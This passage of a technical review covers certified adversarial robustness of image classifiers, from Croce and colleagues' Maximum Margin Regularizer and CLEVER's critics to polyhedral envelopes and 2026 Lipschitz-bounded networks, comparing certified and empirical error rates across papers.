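At $(1, 1)$ the margin is 1, which gives $d_D = 1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, while $d_B = 1$. The boundary point $(0.5, 0.5)$ lies inside the region, so 0.71 is the exact minimal perturbation.

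### The regularizer

In normally trained networks, the linear regions are so small that the certificate is of no practical use. Croce and colleagues therefore added a training penalty that enlarges both distances, the Maximum Margin Regularizer or MMR:

$$\mathrm{MMR}(x) = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{d_B(x)}{\gamma_B}\Big) + \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{\overline{d_D}(x)}{\gamma_D}\Big).$$

Each term is zero once its distance reaches the threshold, $\gamma_B$ or $\gamma_D$. With both thresholds set to 1, the point $(2, 0.5)$ in the example has a penalty of 0.5, entirely from the term for the edge of its region. The point $(1, 1)$ has a penalty of about 0.29, entirely from the term for the decision boundary.

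The bar over $d_D$ marks a signed distance, which uses the correct class $y$ in place of the predicted one:

$$\overline{d_D}(x) = \min_{s\neq y}\ \frac{f_y(x) - f_s(x)}{\|V^{(L+1)}_y - V^{(L+1)}_s\|_q}.$$

The signed distance to the decision boundary is negative for a misclassified point. Without the sign, training could reduce the penalty by moving such a point further into the wrong class.

MMR as written moves only the nearest hyperplane of each kind, which makes training slow. Croce and colleagues averaged the first term over the $k_B$ nearest region hyperplanes and the second over the $k_D$ nearest decision hyperplanes. They set $k_D$ to the number of classes and lowered $k_B$ steadily during training, from 10% to 2% of the hidden units. They added $\lambda$ times this penalty to the cross-entropy loss, and raised $\lambda$ from a tenth of its final value to the full value over the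 first ten of 100 epochs. Both schedules made training more stable.

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) chose the thresholds by grid search, which usually led to equal values of about 1.5 to 2 times the radius $\epsilon$ they wanted to certify. In their released code, for instance, the MNIST convolutional network has $\lambda = 0.5$ and both thresholds at 0.2, for $\epsilon = 0.1$. Half of the examples in each of its training batches were adversarial.

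### Why larger regions help other verifiers

Each region hyperplane marks where one hidden unit switches on or off. If all of these hyperplanes are further than $\epsilon$ from the input, no allowed perturbation can switch any unit. KW then needs no triangle relaxations, so its bound is exact, and the mixed-integer solver has no binary variables to branch on. Networks rarely reach this ideal, but each hyperplane that training pushes out of the ball removes one unit that could loosen KW's bound or slow the solver. This is also a reason to penalise many hyperplanes at once, since moving only one away would help the verifiers little.

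Croce and colleagues tested how much the region term matters by training networks with only the decision-boundary term. They measured average $l_2$ distances on 1,000 test points, using KW for the certificates and the Carlini–Wagner attack for the upper bounds. For an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the average certificate was 0.69 with the full penalty and 0.35 without the region term, while the attack distance was 1.69 either way. For a ten-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the certificates were 0.68 and 0.13, and the attack distances were 1.18 and 1.15. The region term mainly makes robustness easier to prove. It also reduced accuracy somewhat in most of these comparisons. In the MNIST case, the test error was 1.51% with the term and 0.93% without it.

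Training with MMR greatly reduced verification time. For a normally trained convolutional network, the mixed-integer solver took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images. The limit was 120 seconds per image, so it ran out of time on nearly every one. For networks trained with MMR at various strengths, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of the images.

### How tight the certificate is

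The paper's own certificate is often much weaker than KW's, even on networks trained with MMR. These are the average certified $l_2$ radii for four such networks:

| Network | Theorem 3.1 | With neighbouring regions | KW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten hidden layers | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
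| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

All the figures from Theorem 3.1 account for the allowed pixel range, and doing so lengthened the certificates by 20% on average. The middle column comes from an extension that crosses the nearest hyperplane, flips the state of the corresponding unit and checks the region on the other side for a decision boundary. If there is none close enough, the certificate grows to the distance of the next hyperplane. Croce and colleagues checked at most five neighbouring regions.

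They describe their bounds as "slightly worse" than KW's, which is accurate for the traffic signs but not for MNIST, where the basic certificate is less than a third of KW's. They used KW and the mixed-integer solver for their main results, so those results reflect the effect of MMR training but not the quality of the certificate from Theorem 3.1.

The theorem has one advantage over KW, which is that it sometimes gives the exact minimal perturbation. With MMR, it did so for nearly all test points on the one-hidden-layer traffic-sign network, about 11% on Fashion-MNIST and 0.2% on MNIST. On convolutional networks, the share was at most 0.09%. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the traffic signs, with 12,596 of 12,630 points (99.7%) in the text and 99.97% in a table.

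These exact distances made it possible to check the Carlini–Wagner attack, which many researchers relied on to measure robustness. The attack overstated robustness on the traffic-sign network. Its changes were at least 10% larger than necessary for 2,330 points, almost a fifth of the inputs, and at least 20% larger for 1,145, with a worst case of 235%. The attack also took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact distances and lower bounds took 1,701.

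### Robust error compared with other training methods

The main comparison covers MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, the German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and Wong and Kolter's small convolutional network, which has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 100 units. For the lower bounds on robust error, they combined adversarial examples from three sources: projected gradient descent (which takes repeated gradient steps within the allowed changes), the mixed-integer solver, and Croce and Hein's region-based search. For the upper bounds, they counted an image as certified if either KW or the solver could certify it. The solver was too slow for $l_2$, so the upper bounds there come from KW alone.

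Each cell below gives the ordinary test error, followed by the lower and upper bounds on the robust test error, all in percent.

| Training method | MNIST, convolutional, $l_\infty$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, convolutional, $l_\infty$, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | MNIST, one hidden layer, $l_2$, $\epsilon = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.91; 74.0–100 | 24.63; 91.0–100 | 1.73; 9.7–66.3 |
| Adversarial training | 0.82; 3.0–100 | 27.04; 52.5–88.5 | 1.15; 2.6–16.9 |
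| KW | 1.26; 4.4–4.4 | 38.91; 46.6–48.0 | 1.19; 2.4–5.2 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 1.32; 4.9–5.7 | 38.88; 50.1–54.1 | – |
| MMR | 1.65; 6.0–6.0 | 34.61; 57.5–61.0 | 2.40; 5.9–8.8 |
| MMR with adversarial training | 1.19; 3.6–3.6 | 35.38; 47.9–54.2 | 1.77; 3.8–6.4 |

The adversarially trained MNIST convolutional network shows why certificates matter. Attacks caused errors on only 3.0% of the images, the lowest rate in that column. The network may well be the most robust of the six, but the verifiers could not certify a single image.

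MMR alone gave higher certified errors than KW in all three columns. It did better when combined with adversarial training, and on the MNIST convolutional network the combination had the lowest certified error, 3.6% against KW's 4.4%. Croce and colleagues evaluated $l_\infty$ robustness on the first 1,000 test images, so this lead amounts to about eight images. They took the figures for ReLU-stability training from Xiao and colleagues, who used the full test sets, so that comparison is not on the same images.

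Croce and colleagues conclude that, for $l_\infty$, the combined method performs better overall than KW. Across the seven $l_\infty$ settings in their full results, the combined method always had lower ordinary test error than KW, but it had lower certified robust error in only two. It is fairer to call this a different trade-off, and sometimes an attractive one. On Fashion-MNIST with the convolutional network, the combined method had a test error of 14.5% and a certified error of 30.7%, compared with 21.7% and 32.4% for KW.

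For $l_2$, KW had the lower certified error in six of the seven settings. Croce and colleagues expected this, because KW training directly optimises the bound they used for the evaluation.

By then, Wong and colleagues had also applied KW to larger networks. On CIFAR-10 at the same $\epsilon$, they had certified a robust error of 46.1% for a residual network with an ordinary error of 31.7%, both lower than for any MMR network in the table. The residual network had more than 100,000 hidden units, against about 6,000 for the small convolutional one, so the result is stronger evidence for the benefit of scale than for which penalty is better.

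Croce and colleagues also trained one-hidden-layer MNIST networks with the 2017 penalty, Cross-Lipschitz regularization, and applied KW's certificate, which is tighter than the 2017 one. At an $l_2$ radius of 0.3, the most provably robust of these networks had a test error of 1.38% and a robust error between 2.5% and 7.2%. The upper bound of 7.2% was far below the 16.9% for adversarial training and slightly above the 6.4% for MMR with adversarial training, which had a higher test error of 1.77%. The 2017 penalty was therefore more effective than its original certificates could prove, at least on a shallow network and an easy data set.

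## How the two papers were received and what followed, 2017 to 2026

NeurIPS published two reviews of Hein and Andriushchenko's paper. One is a neutral summary in three sentences. In the other, the reviewer checked the proof of Theorem 2.1, the certificate from local gradients, and called the theorem "a significant contribution". The reviewer found the experiments "not very insightful", because they used very simple models on small data sets, and leaned towards acceptance with "mixed feelings".

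This reviewer also disputed two statements about earlier work, and Hein and Andriushchenko adjusted both in the revised arXiv text. They had written that the main attacks ignored the allowed pixel range, but the reviewer named two that respected it, one of them the original method of Szegedy and colleagues. In the revision, they write that the main attacks enforce the range by clipping pixel values afterwards. Their own attack still had an advantage, since clipping a change after the search does not in general give the smallest change within the range. They had also written that deep learning rarely used penalties on a classifier's derivatives, which the reviewer called a well-known strategy. They kept this sentence but added "but see" with two references.

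The reviewer ended by asking whether closeness in a p-norm reflects visual closeness, given that adversarial examples exist even where the gradient is small. A simpler explanation for the observation about gradients is that the theorem needs a small gradient throughout a ball, not just at the input. But the doubt about norms is justified. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, yet the Euclidean change is usually far larger than the radius of 0.3 that the 2019 paper used for MNIST, and neither paper's certificates cover such a shift.

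### Whether the guarantee was the first

Taken literally, the claim in the 2017 paper's abstract to give formal guarantees "for the first time" is wrong, although the reviewer agreed with it as far as they knew. A few months earlier, Katz and colleagues had used Reluplex to certify radii around individual inputs. These radii are lower bounds for specific inputs, which Hein and Andriushchenko claimed to be the first to give. At the same conference as the 2017 paper, Peck and colleagues presented *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations*, in which they also derived such bounds for neural networks.

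Hein and Andriushchenko calculated their certificate with a formula instead of a solver's search, so they could compute it for networks with image inputs. Their theorem covers any classifier with continuous gradients, including kernel methods.

### CLEVER and the problem with sampling

Weng and colleagues extended the 2017 theorem to ReLU networks, whose gradients are discontinuous, by replacing the gradient norm with the largest one-sided directional derivative in the ball. They then estimated this quantity instead of bounding it, and called the resulting score CLEVER ("Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness"). To compute it, they drew batches of random points from the ball, recorded the largest gradient norm in each batch, and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit. They used the fitted limit in place of the local cross-Lipschitz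 constant. This requires only ordinary gradient computations, so it worked even on large ImageNet classifiers.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If the samples miss the steepest points, the estimated constant is too small and the radius too large, so a security guarantee based on that radius would overstate the classifier's robustness.

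Goodfellow's counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network, so that each pixel is rounded to one of a few hundred levels. The network behaves almost as before, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, which random samples almost never hit. CLEVER would treat the classifier as constant and rate it highly robust. A staircase is not Lipschitz continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it. Goodfellow therefore replaced the jumps with steep ramps, which make the function Lipschitz continuous and can be so narrow that sampling is very unlikely to find them. Rounding errors can accidentally have a similar effect, which CLEVER does not detect.

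Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that they had designed the score for people who know how their own network processes its input. Such a user can keep the staircase when computing the network's output and treat it as the identity when computing gradients. They tried this with two transformations on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images, and neither made the network look more robust than it was. For the class with the second-highest score, the average CLEVER radius fell from 0.142 without any transformation to 0.102 after reducing each colour channel to three bits, and to 0.115 after JPEG compression.

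The reply covers a staircase the user knows about, but not sharp features that arise during training, because nobody would know to replace them. The score also remains an estimate.

The same paper contains a less noticed result that is a real guarantee. For a twice differentiable margin $g$, let $m$ be its value at the input, $b$ the norm of its gradient there, and $a$ the largest norm of its matrix of second derivatives within the ball. Then

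$$g(x+\delta) \ge m - b\,\|\delta\| - \tfrac{1}{2}a\,\|\delta\|^2,$$

so the decision cannot change for any $\delta$ inside the ball with

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{-b + \sqrt{b^2 + 2am}}{a}.$$

For the earlier example $g(y) = y^2 - 0.25$ at $y = 1$, the formula gives 0.32, compared with 0.29 from the 2017 theorem and a true distance of 0.5. The function $1 - 10{,}000\,y^2$ has zero gradient at $y = 0$, so the gradient there doesn't show how close the function is to changing sign. Here $a = 20{,}000$, and the formula gives exactly the true distance of 0.01. Weng and colleagues still estimated $a$ by sampling in their experiments, so their numbers are not certificates. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the two kinds of score were close, and each was larger for some images.

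### Certified bounds for deeper networks

Much of the same team also worked on certified bounds. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) called the 2017 paper "a pioneering work" but noted that it worked out the bound for only one hidden layer and required differentiable activations, which excludes ReLU. They acknowledged that their own CLEVER score came without a certificate.

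They proposed two replacements. Fast-Lip bounds the local Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with several layers, which makes it the direct successor to the 2017 formula. Fast-Lin uses linear bounds instead of gradients. If a unit's input can range from $l < 0$ to $u > 0$, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope $u/(u-l)$ and carries these bounds through to the output. On small networks, the certified radii were within a factor of two to three of the exact distances from Reluplex, and computing them was more than 10,000 times faster. Networks with seven layers and over 10,000 units took tens of seconds on one processor core.

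Fast methods cannot avoid some looseness. Weng and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimal $l_1$ perturbation of every ReLU network to within a factor of $0.99 \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of units.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) made a separate criticism of the training penalty in *MMA Training*. They wrote that controlling the Lipschitz constant only at the data points is "often too local", while constraining it globally often harms accuracy. Their alternative finds the shortest successful adversarial change for each training point and reduces the loss there, which pushes the decision boundary away, but it provides no certificate. They also noted that the 2019 paper's approach applies only to ReLU networks and had so far improved robustness only to small perturbations.

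The point about locality is right in principle, as the function $1 - 10{,}000\,y^2$ shows. But Ding and colleagues' further remark that such methods had "not achieved strong robustness" does not hold for every problem. Croce and colleagues could certify most images on a shallow MNIST network trained with the 2017 penalty, so the penalty had flattened that network well beyond the training points.

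### MMR-Universal: one penalty for every norm

A network that is robust to perturbations measured in one norm may be vulnerable to those measured in another. *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1* (Croce and Hein, 2019) extended the linear-region approach to all of these norms at once and showed that it is enough to control the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ distances.

Suppose that no region boundary or decision hyperplane comes within $l_1$-distance $\epsilon_1$ or $l_\infty$-distance $\epsilon_\infty$ of the input. Each hyperplane then has both balls on the same side. A half-space that contains two sets also contains every line segment between them, so the guarantee covers the convex hull of the two balls and not just their union. If neither ball contains the other, the largest $l_p$-ball that fits inside the hull has radius

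$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q)^{1/q}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fractional part of $\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty$. For $p = 2$ and a whole-number ratio, this is simply $\sqrt{\epsilon_1\epsilon_\infty}$.

The gain over the union is large for images. On MNIST, with $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon_\infty = 0.1$, the largest $l_2$-ball inside the hull has radius 0.316, compared with 0.105 for the union. As the number of pixels grows, the union's radius shrinks but the hull's stays the same.

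The regularizer, MMR-Universal, adds the 2019 penalty for $l_1$ to the one for $l_\infty$. Croce and Hein trained convolutional networks with it and measured the robust test error against an attacker who can make any change within the $l_1$, $l_2$ or $l_\infty$ radius. They again used KW and the mixed-integer solver to certify the networks. The last column gives the lowest upper bound among the ten other training methods. All errors are in percent.

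| Data | $\epsilon_1$; $\epsilon_2$; $\epsilon_\infty$ | Test error | Robust error, lower–upper | Best other upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 3.04 | 12.4–20.8 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1; 0.3; 0.1 | 18.57 | 43.5–52.9 | 86.8 |
| Traffic signs | 3; 0.2; 4/255 | 15.98 | 51.6–52.4 | 80.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2; 0.1; 2/255 | 46.96 | 63.8–64.6 | 98.0 |

No other method gave a useful guarantee on all four data sets, although most were trained for only one norm. On the traffic signs, the MMR-Universal network is provably more robust than the networks from all but one of the other methods, because its upper bound of 52.4% is below their lower bounds. The exception is adversarial training on all three norms, which had a lower bound of 45.2%.

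Training for the guarantee may have reduced actual robustness somewhat on MNIST. Attacks caused errors on 12.4% of images for MMR-Universal, but only 4.7% for a network adversarially trained in $l_\infty$, whose robustness nobody could certify. Ordinary accuracy also fell, most clearly on CIFAR-10, where MMR-Universal misclassified nearly half of the unaltered images.

### Polyhedral envelopes and the size of linear regions

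In *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization*, Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk (2019) kept the geometric penalty but dropped the linear regions. They downloaded the networks that Croce and colleagues had released, but did not report those networks' certificates from Theorem 3.1 because "in practice, it only gives trivial results". They wrote that the linear regions are very small even in robust models.

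This is fair for the convolutional networks that mattered most by then, but too sweeping in general. On the shallow traffic-sign network, the certificate was as large as KW's and nearly always exact, and on the ten-layer Fashion-MNIST network it was almost as good. Liu and colleagues worked with MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the certificate had always been weaker or was rarely exact.

Their method starts with a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the input. For each rival class $i$, it computes an affine function $\langle U_i, z\rangle + p_i$ that is never larger than the true margin anywhere in the ball. The decision cannot change at any point of the ball where all of these functions are positive. The certified radius is therefore

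$$\min\Big\{\epsilon,\ \min_i \frac{\langle U_i, x\rangle + p_i}{\|U_i\|_q}\Big\},$$

or zero if one of the functions is negative at the input. The fraction is again the distance formula for linear classifiers. Hidden units may switch state inside the ball, since the affine bounds allow for it, whereas Theorem 3.1 stops at the nearest switch. KW's test at a fixed radius either succeeds or fails, but this certificate can also give partial credit. Between 10% and 20% of CIFAR-10 test images failed KW's test and still received a positive radius.

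The training penalty has the same form as MMR but uses these distances instead of the distances to the edges of the linear region. The table compares networks of the same architecture, all for $l_\infty$. Each cell gives the ordinary test error and then the robust error according to the mixed-integer solver, both in percent.

| Training method | MNIST, convolutional, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, convolutional, $\epsilon = 2/255$ |
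|---|---|---|
| MMR with adversarial training | 1.19; 3.60 | 35.36; 54.20 |
| KW | 1.21; 4.40 | 39.27; 48.00 |
| Polyhedral envelope with adversarial training | 0.48; 1.47 | 26.66; 47.87 |

Liu and colleagues call these robust errors exact, but the ones for MMR and KW match Croce and colleagues' upper bounds, which for the MMR network on CIFAR-10 were about six points above the lower bound. Those bounds also come from 1,000 images, while a figure such as 47.87% must come from a larger set. The 0.13-point difference between KW and the envelope method on CIFAR-10 is therefore not meaningful, but the drop in ordinary error from 39% to 27% and the improvement on MNIST are.

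The new method was still best at small radii. On MNIST with a larger network, it was slightly better than the competing method CROWN-IBP at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and 0.2, but worse at 0.3 and 0.4, where more units can switch and the linear bounds become loose.

### Certified robustness in 2025 and 2026

CROWN-IBP is one of several methods that use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. These bounds are looser than KW's, but training with them works better. The leading methods for $l_\infty$ now train with both IBP bounds and adversarial examples, then prove robustness with a separate branch-and-bound verifier, which splits the problem into cases.

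De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, improved on this recipe by also training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. The resulting accuracies, averaged over six runs, are the best so far for certified training of ReLU networks:

| Data | $\epsilon$ ($l_\infty$) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
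| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | 1/255 | 28.62% | 14.12% |

At $\epsilon = 2/255$ on CIFAR-10, De Palma's certified accuracy is about as high as the 2019 combination of MMR and adversarial training achieved on unperturbed images. Part of the gain comes from a larger network and a verifier that can run for up to ten minutes per image.

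De Palma mentions MMR and the polyhedral envelope penalty as earlier work but does not include them in the comparisons. Two practices from the 2019 experiments are still standard, however. Researchers add adversarial examples to a penalty that makes proofs easier, and they certify with a stronger tool than the one used in training. The gap between measured and provable robustness has also persisted. The adversarially trained teacher for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 withstood AutoAttack, a set of attacks that Croce and Hein published in 2020, on 73.3% of images, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the 500 images it was run on.

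Local Lipschitz constants have become a research topic of their own. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) traces work on them from CLEVER and Fast-Lip to branch-and-bound methods that are nearly as tight as mixed-integer solvers. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review that shares material with *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), treats global and local bounds as established ways to obtain certificates. It lists a general perturbation bound based on Hölder's inequality among results that were missing or incorrect in earlier work. The 2017 proof had already used that inequality for every $l_p$-norm.

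The 2017 formula for one hidden layer has little use now, but Xu and Sivaranjani still use its main step, which is to bound how much each unit's slope can vary within a ball around the input. They do this for every unit of a deep network, tightening the bounds from one layer to the next.

The most surprising development was that global Lipschitz constants can give useful guarantees for deep networks. Hein and Andriushchenko had called it "obvious" that these constants would be too coarse, which was true of the networks people trained then but not in general, because different scores can produce the same decisions. For two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is a score with Lipschitz constant 1, and dividing it by that constant gives the exact minimal perturbation at every input.

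Researchers now build networks whose global Lipschitz constant is 1 by design. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve Euclidean length, so multiplying the layers' constants no longer inflates the bound. It mixes information between neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some of the features by one position, which also preserves length. The certificate is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, as in the linear case, and takes almost no extra computation.

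Earlier Lipschitz-based networks mostly had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger helped little. LipNeXt has versions with one to two billion parameters, and its results kept improving with size. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy at an $l_2$ radius of 1 by up to 8% over the earlier networks. De Palma notes that Lipschitz-based methods also do better than certified ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 at the larger $l_\infty$ radius of 8/255.
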